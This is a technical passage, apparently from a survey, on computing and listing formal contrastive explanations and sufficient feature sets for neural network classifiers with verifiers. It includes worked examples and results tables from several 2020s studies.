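Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. The number of switches makes the problem hard, because twenty ReLUs have about a million combinations of cases and each additional ReLU doubles that number. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) note in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that the problem is NP-complete.

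Bound propagation often makes an exact solution unnecessary. It starts with the ranges of the free features and computes limits on the neurons' values, layer by layer. At the output, this gives a lower bound on the predicted class's lead over its rivals. If the bound is positive, there is no witness. If it is negative, a witness may or may not exist, because the limits may include combinations of values that never occur together.

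A small example has one free feature x between −1 and 1 and two ReLUs, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x). The predicted class leads by 1.5 − h₁ − h₂. Each ReLU can reach 1, so if we track only a range for each neuron, the lower bound on the lead is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which doesn't show whether the prediction can change. But the two ReLUs never reach 1 together, and bounds that depend on x take this into account: h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so the lead is at least 0.5 and no witness exists.

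We can also prove this by splitting the problem in two. If x ≥ 0, then h₂ = 0 and the lead is 1.5 − x. If x < 0, then h₁ = 0 and the lead is 1.5 + x. The lead is at least 0.5 in both cases. Large networks usually need such splits, because even linear bounds become loose after many layers. Alternating between bounds and splits is called branch and bound. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, first run a quick adversarial attack, which follows the network's slopes towards another class. If the attack fails, they compute bounds, split a ReLU wherever the bounds are inconclusive, and keep looking for witnesses in each part.

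### Why proofs cost more than witnesses

One run of the network confirms a witness, but an attack that fails proves nothing, since a better attack might have succeeded.

To certify a contrastive explanation with three pixels, we need one witness and three proofs, each with only two pixels free. A minimal sufficient set of 100 pixels out of 784 requires 100 witnesses and one proof, but that proof must cover every combination of changes to the other 684 pixels. Small contrastive explanations are therefore much easier to certify than sufficient sets, although searching for one may require harder proofs than certifying it does.

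In practice every verifier has a time limit, so some calls return "unknown". If this happens after we fix feature t, the safe choice is to free t again. The latest witness still proves that the free features can change the prediction, but the final set may not be minimal. If we left t fixed, the final set might not be able to change the prediction.

When the verifier times out on a feature during the search for a sufficient set, it is safe to keep that feature fixed, so Elsaleh and colleagues treat a timeout as if the verifier had found a witness. The final set is sufficient but may be larger than necessary. De Palma and colleagues show this effect on a small network trained on breast cancer data with nine features. Their program proves that it can free features 1 to 5 and 8, finds a witness for feature 6, and times out on features 7 and 9. It returns {6,7,9}, although it hasn't shown that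 7 and 9 matter.

They propose to also free the undecided features and mark them as unknown. Later verifier calls then have more free features, which makes witnesses easier to find. In the example, feature 7 is unknown, and the verifier now finds witnesses for 8 and 9. The result is {6,7,8,9}, which is larger, but three of its four features have a witness.

However, these witnesses prove less than those of the ordinary search. There, the verifier has already proved that the free features cannot change the prediction without feature i, so a witness found after freeing i shows that i is relevant and leads to a contrastive explanation that contains it. If some of the free features are unknown, there is no such proof, so the other free features may be enough to change the prediction without i, and i may be irrelevant.

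### Fewer calls by halving the list

Fixing one feature at a time is wasteful when the contrastive explanation is small. If it has three of 784 pixels, about 780 calls only confirm that a pixel can be fixed. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, use dichotomic search, which fixes many features with one call:

1. Put the features in some order, and start with an empty set S of confirmed features.
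2. Find the shortest initial stretch of the list that allows a witness when it is free together with S. Halving works here as it does when looking up a word in a dictionary, because a longer stretch never loses a witness.
3. Move the last feature of this stretch to S, since the stretch does not work without it. Fix everything after it for good.
4. Repeat with the rest of the stretch until S alone is prediction-changing.

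In the one-neuron network, the search frees features in the order 4, 3, 2, 1 and first finds a witness when features 4, 3 and 2 are free. It adds feature 2 to S and keeps feature 1 fixed from then on. In the next round, freeing feature 4 along with S is not enough, but freeing features 4 and 3 along with S is, so the search adds feature 3 to S. Freeing only the features in S = {2,3} is enough to change the prediction, so the search ends.

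Each round takes about log₂(m) calls, so a result with k features takes about k·log₂(m). For 784 pixels, log₂(m) is about 9.6, so a result with 3 features takes about 30 calls instead of 784. The advantage shrinks as k grows and disappears at around 80 features.

The contrastive explanations in Izza and Marques-Silva's experiments were often larger than this. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and ten classes of German traffic signs (GTSRB), and let each pixel change by at most 0.008 to 0.15, depending on the network. On the larger fully connected digit network, the average contrastive explanation had 186 pixels, and dichotomic search took 1,235 calls, while trying the pixels one by one would have taken about 784.

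The second algorithm, SwiftCXp, runs many calls in parallel. With 30 processes, it cuts the list into 30 parts and tests 30 stretches at once. It can find one feature among 784 in two rounds, whereas halving takes ten. When few features remain, it switches to a test where each process fixes a different feature and leaves the others free. If no process finds a witness, all 30 features belong to the result, and the algorithm can add them to S together.

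If several processes find witnesses, SwiftCXp fixes only one of their features, because there may be no witness with all of them fixed. In the one-neuron network, starting with every feature free, we can fix either feature 1 or feature 2 and still find a witness, but there is none if we fix both.

Izza and Marques-Silva also use the first adversarial example as a filter, as in step 2 of the simple search. On the digit networks, the filter left 49% to 72% of the pixels to examine. On the traffic-sign networks, it left 99%, because the adversarial example differed from the original image in nearly every pixel.

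They gave each test up to four hours:

| Network | Average pixels in the result | Dichotomic search: tests that timed out | Dichotomic search: average time of the rest | SwiftCXp: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small fully connected | 66 | 35% | 75 s | 91 s |
| Digits, fully connected | 186 | 20% | 611 s | 588 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 572 | 100% | – | 933 s |
| Signs, small convolutional | 130 | 100% | – | 18 s |
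| Signs, fully connected | 216 | 100% | – | 68 s |

SwiftCXp's clearest advantage is that it finished every test. On the two fully connected digit networks, it was on average about as fast as dichotomic search or slower, even though it had 30 processes instead of one. But the averages for dichotomic search exclude the tests that timed out, which were probably the hardest.

The paper also reports very few calls for SwiftCXp, such as 34 for the traffic-sign results with 216 pixels. These must be counts of parallel batches, because a contrastive explanation with 216 pixels needs at least 216 separate proofs, one for each pixel we might try to leave out.

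The order of the pixels affects the speed of the search. Izza and Marques-Silva ranked them by how strongly each affects the output. They also tried ranking them by LIME scores, which worked poorly. Many pixels with high LIME scores were not in the explanation, while some with lower scores were. This is weak evidence against LIME, since a pixel missing from one contrastive explanation can belong to another.

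### Larger networks, but only sufficient sets

Most work on larger networks has looked for sufficient sets. Izza and colleagues credit VeriX, a program that Wu, Wu and Barrett published in 2023, with handling networks of a few hundred neurons. VeriX tests features one at a time, while its successor, VeriX+ (2024), tests them in batches and halves any batch that fails. VeriX+ also tests features in a better order, which affects the size of the set it finds.

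De Palma and colleagues' program, FaVeX, starts by testing features in batches, as VeriX+ does, but switches to testing them one at a time after the first failure on a single feature, because later batches rarely succeed. It also saves time by starting each problem from the parts into which the verifier split the previous one. When it frees one more feature, it looks for a witness by taking the input that came closest to changing the class in the previous call and varying only the new feature. This narrow search produced most of the gain on small networks. Reusing the splits cut the time by over 40% on a network with 100 ReLUs but didn't help on networks with tens of thousands.

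Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, free whole batches without testing them in any order. Bound propagation gives them a linear formula for each rival class i that is never lower than the rival's lead over the predicted class. In a linear formula, the features' worst effects simply add up. If bᵢ is the formula's value at the actual input and cᵢⱼ is the most that feature j can add to it, the program can free all features in a set A when

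bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ ≤ 0 for every rival class i,

where the sum runs over the features j in A. Testing the features separately would not be enough. In the one-neuron network, we can free feature 2 or feature 3 without changing the prediction, but not both. The sum detects this, because the predicted class leads by 1.5 and each of the two features can reduce the lead by 1.

The condition also helps locate contrastive explanations. If it holds for A, then A is not prediction-changing, so every contrastive explanation includes at least one feature outside A. Boumazouza and colleagues use the condition only to find sufficient sets. They choose a large batch of features with a quick greedy rule, compute tighter bounds, and repeat. The final set is sufficient, but it may not be minimal because the bounds can be too loose to show that another feature can be removed. To get a minimal set, they run VeriX+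 on the remaining features.

All results in this table are sufficient sets, and the times are averages per image. De Palma and colleagues rebuilt the search strategies of VeriX and VeriX+ with their own verifier. The permitted changes and the computers differ between the studies, so only rows for the same network are comparable.

| Network | Method | Features in the set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
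| Digits, 20 ReLUs | VeriX strategy | 71 | 183 s |
| Digits, 20 ReLUs | VeriX+ strategy | 71 | 65 s |
| Digits, 20 ReLUs | FaVeX | 71 | 21 s |
| Digits, about 230,000 ReLUs | FaVeX, undecided features fixed | 452, none with a witness | 14,318 s |
| Digits, about 230,000 ReLUs | FaVeX, undecided features free | 457, of which 207 with a witness | 4,447 s |
| Signs, convolutional | VeriX+ | 338 | 185 s |
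| Signs, convolutional | FAME | 322 | 7 s |
| Signs, convolutional | FAME, then VeriX+ | 322 | 138 s |

The step from 20 to 230,000 ReLUs is large, but the sufficient sets are also large. Averaged over three images, a sufficient set contains 457 pixels, or 58% of the image, and the verifier reached no decision on more than half of these pixels within its 60-second limit. De Palma and colleagues took this network from research on training for provable robustness. Such training makes proofs easier than on an ordinary network of the same size.

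FAME's sets are not always smaller. On a fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME followed by VeriX+ produced sets of 333 features on average, compared with 313 for VeriX+ alone, but it took 9 seconds instead of 56.

Elsaleh and colleagues try to avoid repeated work inside the verifier. When the verifier proves that a combination of active and inactive ReLUs is impossible, they store it as a "conflict". The verifier can then skip that combination in any later call with the same network and a smaller region of inputs, because the conflict remains valid there. They tested this on a convolutional traffic-sign network, where free features could take any value. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced reusable conflicts. On those, the average sufficient set shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 features within the time limit. Their reported 1.9-times speed-up comes from a different task, checking a controller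 for docking spacecraft.

Conflicts may be more useful in the search for a contrastive explanation than in the search for a sufficient set. Each time the contrastive search finds a witness, it fixes another feature, which shrinks the region, so earlier conflicts remain valid. When the search for a sufficient set frees a feature, the region grows, and earlier conflicts may no longer be valid.

### The smallest set and the limits of greedy search

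The methods described so far find a minimal contrastive explanation, which may not be the smallest. To find a smallest one, Izza and Marques-Silva use the duality between contrastive explanations and sufficient sets. They collect some sufficient sets, compute a smallest hitting set of the collection, and use the verifier to check whether it is prediction-changing. If it is, it is a smallest contrastive explanation, because every contrastive explanation must hit the same sufficient sets. Otherwise, the features outside it form a new sufficient set, which they shrink and add to the collection, then repeat the process.

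Suppose we know only the sufficient set {1,2} of the one-neuron network and choose {2} as the hitting set. Changing feature 2 alone cannot change the prediction, so {1,3,4} is sufficient, and we can shrink it to {1,3}. The smallest set that hits both {1,2} and {1,3} is {1}, and the verifier finds a witness for {1}.

This loop can take a very large number of rounds, and work in complexity theory suggests that a shortcut is unlikely. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues consider feature sets that keep or change a prediction with at least a given probability, calculated from a fixed dataset. They prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm for explaining a single neural network prediction can even guarantee a set within some fixed multiple of the smallest size. This holds even if the dataset has only one entry.

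Finding a merely minimal set for a single prediction is also hard when the definition uses probabilities. Dropping one feature at a time can get stuck. Suppose two features can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the class is 1 at (1,1) and wherever neither feature equals 1. The input is (1,1), and we want a set that keeps class 1 with at least 50% probability when all values are equally likely. Fixing both features works. If we release either one, the probability falls to 1/3, so the search stops. But the empty set also works, because five of the nine inputs have class 1. This can't happen under the strict definitions with "for all" and "there exists", so one pass is enough for them.

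Bassan and colleagues found that the difficulty disappears for sets that explain a model's average behaviour over a whole dataset. For these sets, adding a feature never lowers the average probability, and the greedy search finds a minimal set in polynomial time. But an applicant cannot learn from such a set which features secured one particular decision.

### Networks that add up their features

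The task is also easier if each feature affects the output separately. A neural additive model has a small network fᵢ for every feature and adds up their outputs:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

With two classes, a neural additive model predicts class 1 if its summed output is at least 0. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds a smallest sufficient set for such a model.

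Suppose the prediction is class 1. For each feature, the algorithm bounds how far changing that feature alone can lower the sum. The exact amount is hard to compute, but the algorithm only needs to rank the features, so the verifier narrows the range for each one until the ranges no longer overlap. It can do this for all features in parallel. Because the effects add up, a smallest sufficient set consists of the features with the largest effects, and a binary search over the ranked list finds how many of them must stay fixed. For 784 features, this search takes about ten further calls to the verifier, whereas finding a smallest set in an ordinary network can take exponentially many calls.

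People usually interpret additive models by plotting each feature's function fᵢ at sampled points. Bassan and colleagues show that this can mislead, because fᵢ may dip sharply between two of those points. A user may then believe that fixing one feature guarantees the prediction, when changing another feature can still overturn it.

The same order leads to a smallest contrastive explanation if we free the most important features first. The sufficient-set search frees the least important first, so we can't reuse it unchanged. For example, the one-neuron network is additive before its threshold. Its sum exceeds the threshold by 1.5, and features 1 to 4 can lower the sum by 2, 1, 1 and 0. If we free the least important features until the prediction changes, we get {2,3,4}, which includes the ignored feature 4. If we begin with the most important feature, we get {1}, the smallest contrastive explanation.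 With more than two classes, the order can differ for each rival class, so we have to run the search once per rival and keep the smallest result.

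## Which changes to the input are allowed

The list of sets depends on the network, the input, and which altered inputs we permit. Permitting more or fewer altered inputs can change the list completely.

### A small neighbourhood or the whole input space

The basic definitions let every free feature take any value in its range. Most neural network studies instead permit only inputs within some distance ε of the actual one, because verifiers cope much better with small regions. Izza and colleagues compare the two choices on a simple formula, not a trained network. It has three real-valued features and gives class 1 if

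0 < x₁ < 2 and 4·x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃,

and class 0 otherwise. The input (1,1,1) gets class 1. Without a limit, a change to any one feature can overturn this. We can set x₁ to 0, or raise x₂ or x₃ to 4. The contrastive explanations are therefore {1}, {2} and {3}, and the only minimal sufficient set is {1,2,3}.

Now suppose we permit only inputs within L1 distance 1, so the absolute changes to all the features add up to at most 1. Setting x₁ to 0 is still possible. But if x₁ stays at 1, x₂ + x₃ can rise only to 3, and it must exceed 4 to change the class. So {1} is both the only contrastive explanation and the only minimal sufficient set. Features 2 and 3 are now irrelevant, although the formula is the same.

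Robustness studies often use the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single feature. All features can then move by the full ε at once, and this formula has six different pairs of lists at the same input:

| Largest change to a feature | Contrastive explanations | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/3 | none | the empty set |
| above 1/3, up to 0.4 | {1,2,3} | {1}, {2}, {3} |
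| above 0.4, up to 0.5 | {1,2}, {1,3} | {1}, {2,3} |
| above 0.5, up to 1 | {1} | {1} |
| above 1, up to 2 | {1}, {2,3} | {1,2}, {1,3} |
| above 2 | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1,2,3} |

At ε = 1.5, the sets are the same as those of the one-neuron network, where features 2 and 3 can replace each other. At ε = 0.45, they are the same as the sets we got by lowering that network's threshold, and features 2 and 3 help only together. Two researchers who choose different values of ε may therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether two features are substitutes.

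The duality holds in every row, since its proof only requires that both kinds of set use the same permitted inputs. In the first row, no permitted input changes the class. Izza and Marques-Silva point out that there is then no contrastive explanation, and the only minimal sufficient set is the empty one. The duality still holds because the empty set hits every set in an empty list. An empty sufficient set proves that the model is robust within ε, but it doesn't distinguish between the features. Their program then reports that ε is too small.

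A prediction-changing set stays prediction-changing as ε grows, and a sufficient set stays sufficient as ε shrinks. But a minimal set may not stay minimal, because a larger ε can make a smaller set prediction-changing. Izza and colleagues give an example with three features and a classifier that gives class 0 at only four points. Within L1 distance 1 of the input, feature 2 is sufficient on its own. Increasing the distance to 1.5 includes two more of the four points, so the only minimal sufficient set becomes {1,3} and feature 2 becomes irrelevant.

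A small ε also makes sufficient sets smaller. Izza and colleagues note that without a limit, minimal sufficient sets often contain up to 65–75% of the features. In their tests with a limit, on six networks for digits and traffic signs, the average set contained between 15% and 44% of the pixels. The smallest sets, with 116 of 784 pixels, came from a convolutional digit network. However, these sets guarantee less. On the digit networks, no pixel could change by more than 0.15, so the guarantee doesn't extend to covering the other pixels or painting over them.

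### Inputs that could occur in practice

A distance limit keeps every value close to the original, but it doesn't exclude combinations that never occur, such as an unmarried husband. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues argue in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) that such combinations distort both kinds of explanation. A sufficient set has to guarantee the prediction even for these impossible inputs, so it may be larger than necessary. A contrastive explanation may rest on a witness that could not exist.

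Their example is a decision list, a series of if-then rules tried in order, for predicting income:

1. If the person is married, predict a high income.
2. Otherwise, if the person is male and his role in the household is not "husband", predict a low income.
3. Otherwise, predict a high income.

The input is a separated man whose household role is "not in family", and the prediction is a low income. Without constraints, changing his marital status to "married" overturns the prediction. But the changed input describes a married man who is "not in family", which contradicts the rule in the data that men who are not in a family are separated.

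Yu and colleagues add such rules to both definitions. A set is sufficient if every input that keeps its values and obeys the rules gets the same class. It is prediction-changing if some input that keeps all the other values and obeys the rules gets another class. These conditions are still exact opposites, so the duality survives as long as the input itself obeys the rules. We can use it to see how the sets change as we add rules:

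| Rules about the data | Contrastive explanations | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | {status}, {role}, {sex} | {status, role, sex} |
| Men not in a family are separated | {role}, {sex} | {role, sex} |
| Also, husbands are married | {sex}, {status, role} | {status, sex}, {role, sex} |

Yu and colleagues give {status, role} as a contrastive explanation under the first rule alone, but it is not minimal under that rule, because changing the role to "husband" is enough. The pair becomes minimal only when we add the rule that husbands are married, which Yu and colleagues extracted from the same data. The last row also has two minimal sufficient sets instead of one, because status and role now limit each other's values and can therefore replace each other.

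They prove that every ordinary minimal sufficient set contains one that is minimal under the rules, and that every contrastive explanation under the rules contains an ordinary one. Rules therefore tend to shrink sufficient sets and enlarge contrastive explanations. The experiments included binarized neural networks, whose weights and neuron outputs can take only two values. For each test input, Yu and colleagues computed the smallest explanations with and without rules, and the averages for four datasets were:

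| Dataset | Smallest sufficient set: no rules | With rules | Smallest contrastive explanation: no rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 4.40 | 2.79 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Lending | 4.36 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 1.90 |
| Recidivism | 7.01 | 4.01 | 1.42 | 1.82 |

In one extreme case, the smallest contrastive explanation for a binarized network grew from 2 features to 13 when inputs had to follow the rules, because the shorter explanation had relied on an input that broke them. Decision lists and boosted trees showed the same pattern, although the smallest sufficient sets for boosted trees on the lending data hardly shrank, from 1.99 to 1.80 features.

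These improvements depend on how accurate the rules are. A solver found the rules by searching the training data for combinations of values that predict another feature without exception. In the small sample that Yu and colleagues print, the rule about men who are not in a family is based on one man, and it is clearly false in general. On data held back from training, the average rule was about 99% accurate, but there were about 2,000 rules per dataset. If these averages are typical, an unseen input breaks about 20 rules, so the rules exclude some real people.

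Rules can also make a set sufficient for reasons that have little to do with the classifier. Suppose a classifier predicts class 1 when at least two of three features are on, and the input is (1,1,0). Feature 3 is off, which counts against class 1, and the only minimal sufficient set is {1,2}. If we add the rules that features 1 and 2 are on whenever feature 3 is off, {3} becomes sufficient, because its value implies that the other two are on. A reader could easily conclude that the classifier treats the absence of feature 3 as evidence for class 1, when the opposite is true. Yu and colleagues partly address this with a program that removes the rules one at a time and reports the ones an explanation depends on, so that people can judge whether they believe those rules.

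### Sufficient with high probability

Another reply is to use the relaxed definition mentioned earlier, which requires only that the prediction stay the same with high probability. Impossible inputs then don't affect the result if they have probability zero. Huang and Marques-Silva describe this definition as a response to the size of ordinary explanations, which can contain more features than people can reason about at once. They doubt that practical methods will ever compute these smaller feature sets for deep networks, because the calculation is so complex.

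In the one-neuron network, suppose we hold feature 1 on and let the others be on or off with equal probability. The network then gives class 1 in 75% of cases, because it only needs feature 2 or feature 3 as well. If we require 70%, {1} is the only minimal set that passes. The explanation shrinks from two features to one, but it leaves out features 2 and 3, just as occlusion did. The set {1} also has no feature in common with the contrastive explanation {2,3}, so we can no longer derive these relaxed sets from the ordinary contrastive explanations.

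The loss is greater when there are many alternatives. The earlier rule with 20 features in ten pairs, which gives class 1 if at least one pair is completely on, has ten minimal sufficient sets of two features each. But a random input has at least one complete pair with probability 1 − (3/4)¹⁰, or about 94%. If we require only 90%, the empty set meets the requirement and the explanation contains no features. The result also depends on the assumed distribution, which must be estimated, whereas the strict definition requires only knowing which inputs are possible.

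### Any other class or a particular one

A driver may not mind much if a car mistakes one speed limit for another, but mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit could be fatal. In such cases we want to know which changes lead to one particular class d. We can require the witness to have class d, but then the duality no longer holds. The opposite of "some permitted input that keeps S has class d" is "no permitted input that keeps S has class d". A set S that meets the second condition rules out d, but the network may still predict a third class.

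Suppose an image has two binary features, x₁ and x₂. The classifier outputs "cat" at (1,1), "fox" at (1,0), and "dog" whenever x₁ is 0. At (1,1), the only contrastive explanation towards "dog" is {1}, and its minimal hitting set is {1}. Holding feature 1 fixed rules out "dog" but doesn't guarantee "cat", because changing feature 2 changes the output to "fox".

We can still recover the sufficient sets if we have the targeted contrastive explanations for every rival class. Here they are {1} for "dog" and {2} for "fox". We combine the lists and drop any set that contains a smaller one, which leaves the ordinary contrastive explanations. Their minimal hitting set, {1,2}, is the sufficient set. This takes many lists when there are many classes, and the list for one dangerous class is not enough.

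*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a method that gives a proof about a class the user chooses. In one example, a network recognises a stop sign and would most easily switch to "no passing", but the user cares about "60 kph". ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect a shift towards "60 kph". It then looks for the longest run of pixels, counted from the start of the ranking, that can all change by up to ε without "60 kph" overtaking "stop", while the rest of the image stays fixed.

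ViTaX searches the list of features by halving it, as dichotomic search does. In an example with 16 features, the check fails for the first 16 and the first 8, succeeds for the first 4, fails for the first 6 and succeeds for the first 5, so ViTaX returns those five.

This set comes with a proof that changing its features by up to ε does not lead to the chosen class. It is therefore not a contrastive explanation, which comes with a witness, a changed input that gets a different prediction. Wang and colleagues call their result a semifactual, an "even if" statement. The proof doesn't rule out a switch to a third class, such as "no passing".

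The proof fails when we add the sixth feature in the illustration, but this is not enough to show that the feature belongs to a targeted contrastive explanation. ViTaX only compares the lowest possible score for "stop" with the highest possible score for "60 kph", and as with bound propagation, a failed check of this kind does not prove that a witness exists. Wang and colleagues report over 30% higher fidelity than existing methods in tests that included digits, letters and traffic signs, but higher fidelity does not make the returned features a list of alternatives.

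Some attribution methods that compare two outputs, such as two image classes or two possible next words from a language model, also have "contrastive" in their names. They are used to explain why a model produced one output and not the other, but they give each feature only a single score for its effect on the difference between the outputs. These scores can stay the same while the contrastive explanations change, as happened when we lowered the threshold of the one-neuron network.

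### A possible change or a guaranteed one

The change in a contrastive explanation may work only if certain other features keep their values. Suppose the bank's network rejects an applicant who has a steady income but neither savings nor a guarantor. {savings} is a contrastive explanation, but adding savings won't get the applicant approved if they also lose the steady income.

The method that Ignatiev and colleagues proposed for this problem in 2026 returns conjunctive counterfactual explanations. Each has three parts: a set of features to change, a witness y that provides their new values, and a support, which is a set of features that must keep their actual values. All remaining features are free. If Y is the set of changed features, D the support and q the class of the witness, then

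for all permitted inputs x: if xᵢ = yᵢ for every i in Y and xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in D, then κ(x) = q.

For the applicant, Y is {savings} and D is {income}. Someone who gets savings and keeps the income will be accepted, with or without a guarantor.

The construction uses both kinds of set:

1. Find a contrastive explanation Y for the actual input, with a witness y.
2. Find a minimal sufficient set for the prediction at the witness, keeping all of Y in it and trying to free only the other features.
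3. The features in this sufficient set that are not in Y are the support.

A minimal sufficient set for the witness can always include all of Y. Suppose a smaller sufficient set left out a feature of Y. We could then return that feature and everything else outside the smaller set to their original values, and the class would still be q. This would change the prediction using only part of Y, which is impossible because Y is minimal.

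The sets of features to change are exactly the contrastive explanations, so the new method leaves their list and the sufficient sets that follow from it unchanged, but adds a guarantee to each explanation. The support depends on the witness and on the order in which we try to free features. A witness that barely gets the new class may need a large support, so for neural networks Ignatiev and colleagues can use an extra solver call to find a witness with a larger margin for the new class.

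"What would have to be different" can also be read more literally. In the theory of the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true in all the closest possible worlds in which A is true. For a classifier, this means listing every input that changes the prediction with the fewest changed features. On boosted trees, the program failed to finish this list within five minutes for 428 of 3,755 predictions, and one completed list had 17,697 inputs. Conjunctive explanations finished for all 3,755 predictions, with a median time of half a second. The comparison covered only trees because the neural networks had continuous features, so the list of closest inputs could be infinite.

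The tests of conjunctive explanations used the small ReLU networks described earlier and boosted trees trained on the same 21 datasets, which had 27 features on average:

| | Boosted trees | ReLU networks | ReLU networks, improved witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features to change, average | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Features in the support, average | 8.2 | 20.6 | 19.3 |
| Share of features left free, average | 58.3% | 17.4% | 22.2% |
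| Explanations that cover only the witness | 0.2% | 21.8% | 11.8% |

The guarantee is much more useful for the trees than for the networks. In more than a fifth of the network explanations, every feature was either changed or fixed, so the explanation covered a single input and gave no more information than an ordinary witness. Using an improved witness roughly halved this share. The supports are large because the networks' minimal sufficient sets are large.

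Ignatiev and colleagues also compared their results with three popular programs that return one altered input without guaranteeing anything about nearby inputs. On the networks, the conjunctive explanations changed no more features than DiCE in 80% of cases, Growing Spheres in 97%, and the method of Wachter and colleagues in almost all cases. The comparison with Wachter's method is not quite fair, because it minimises the total size of the changes, not the number of changed features. DiCE was faster on boosted trees.

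A sufficient set can add a guarantee to the output of these programs too, and it sometimes reveals unnecessary changes. Ignatiev and colleagues computed a minimal sufficient set for each of DiCE's altered inputs. For 9% of the inputs on the networks and 23% on the trees, this set left out at least one feature that DiCE had changed, so restoring that feature's original value would not have affected the new prediction.

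None of these tests restricted the features to realistic combinations. Rules that do so can break the construction, because the proof mixes values from the witness and the original input, and the rules may forbid that mixture. Suppose two binary features must always be equal, the class is their common value, and the input is (1,1). The only contrastive explanation is {1,2}, with the witness (0,0). But either feature alone is sufficient for the prediction at the witness, so no minimal sufficient set contains both. Keeping both features at their new values still guarantees the changed prediction, although one of them is redundant.

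## How the subsets are listed one after another

Running the search for a single explanation again with the features in another order may return the same set. To list the alternatives, we have to steer each new search away from the sets we already found, and we have to know when none are left. The duality lets us do both. MARCO, an algorithm from 2016, uses it to list the minimal unsatisfiable subsets and minimal correction subsets of contradictory statements. Ignatiev and colleagues adapted the method to classifiers in 2020.

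### One new set per round

The loop resembles the earlier search for a smallest contrastive explanation, but it does not stop at the first success. It keeps two lists, one of minimal sufficient sets and one of contrastive explanations. Both start empty. Each round then works as follows:

1. Propose a candidate, which is a minimal hitting set of the sufficient sets found so far that is not yet on the list of contrastive explanations.
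2. Ask the verifier whether changing the candidate's features can change the prediction.
3. If it can, add the candidate to the contrastive explanations.
4. If it cannot, the features outside the candidate are sufficient. Shrink them to a minimal sufficient set and add that to the other list.

The loop stops when there is no candidate left.

A candidate that passes the test in step 2 needs no shrinking. If we drop any one of its features, changing the rest leaves some sufficient set on the list untouched, so the prediction cannot change. The set found in step 4 is always new because it shares no feature with the candidate, while every sufficient set already on the list shares at least one.

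For the one-neuron network at the input (1,1,1,1), the loop takes four rounds if it tries to drop features in the order 1 to 4:

| Candidate | Can changing it change the prediction? | New set |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | no | sufficient set {1,3} |
| {1} | yes, witness (0,1,1,1) | contrastive explanation {1} |
| {3} | no | sufficient set {1,2} |
| {2,3} | yes, witness (1,0,0,1) | contrastive explanation {2,3} |

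The empty candidate changes nothing, so the first round starts from all four features. Feature 1 has to stay. Feature 2 can go, because features 1 and 3 together still bring the sum to 3. Feature 3 then has to stay and feature 4 can go, which leaves {1,3}. The third round starts from the features outside {3}, which are 1, 2 and 4. Only feature 4 can go, which leaves {1,2}. The sufficient sets {1,3} and {1,2} have the minimal hitting sets {1} and {2,3}. Once both hitting sets are on the list, no candidate remains.

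Both lists are complete when the loop finishes. Suppose a contrastive explanation Y were still missing. Y hits every sufficient set, so it contains a minimal hitting set H of the sufficient sets found so far. H cannot be on the list of contrastive explanations, because Y would then contain a smaller one and would not be minimal. So H is still a candidate, and the loop has not finished. Once it finishes, the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets found. Taking minimal hitting sets twice returns the original collection, so the list of sufficient sets is complete too.

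If the verifier times out while we shrink a sufficient set, the set may keep an unnecessary feature. The list of contrastive explanations is still correct, because the arguments for it rely only on the sets being sufficient, not minimal. We can then compute the minimal sufficient sets from that list at the end. A timeout on a candidate is more serious because, although we can set the candidate aside and continue, we can no longer prove that the lists are complete.

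### Choosing the candidates

A separate solver generates the candidates without using the network. In Izza and Marques-Silva's version for neural networks, this solver has one yes/no variable per feature, for "free" or "fixed". Every sufficient set on the list adds the condition that at least one of its features is free, and every contrastive explanation adds the condition that at least one of its features is fixed. Any choice that meets all the conditions can be a candidate, even if it is not a minimal hitting set. The program therefore has to shrink the set of free features if changing them can change the prediction, and the set of fixed features otherwise.

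Because of these conditions, a search for contrastive explanations also finds many different sufficient sets. Suppose that every sufficient set found so far contains pixel 5. The candidate {5} then hits all of them. If changing pixel 5 alone changes the prediction, the pixel is necessary. If not, the loop must return a sufficient set without it. The search therefore moves away from features that all the known sets share. Running the single search repeatedly in random orders does not guarantee this. The loop's guarantee is modest, though, since a new set may differ from an old one in only one or two features.

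Ignatiev and colleagues reverse the loop, proposing minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations and testing whether they are sufficient. On the one-neuron network, this finds both contrastive explanations before any sufficient set. The candidate ∅ fails and yields {2,3}, the candidate {2} fails and yields {1}, and then {1,2} and {1,3} prove sufficient. Early candidates are small and usually fail, and each failure adds a set of the other kind. Someone who wants sufficient sets and may have to stop early is therefore better off proposing candidate contrastive explanations.

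### Listing contrastive explanations directly

We can also list contrastive explanations without using sufficient sets. After finding one, we add the condition that at least one of its features keeps its actual value, and look for another witness. The new witness cannot change every feature in the old explanation, so shrinking its set of changed features gives a new explanation. For the one-neuron network, {1} might come first. Feature 1 then has to stay on, and the next witness could be (1,0,0,0), whose changed features shrink to {2,3}. Now feature 1 and at least one of features 2 and 3 have to stay on, so the sum is at least 3, no witness is left, and the list is complete.

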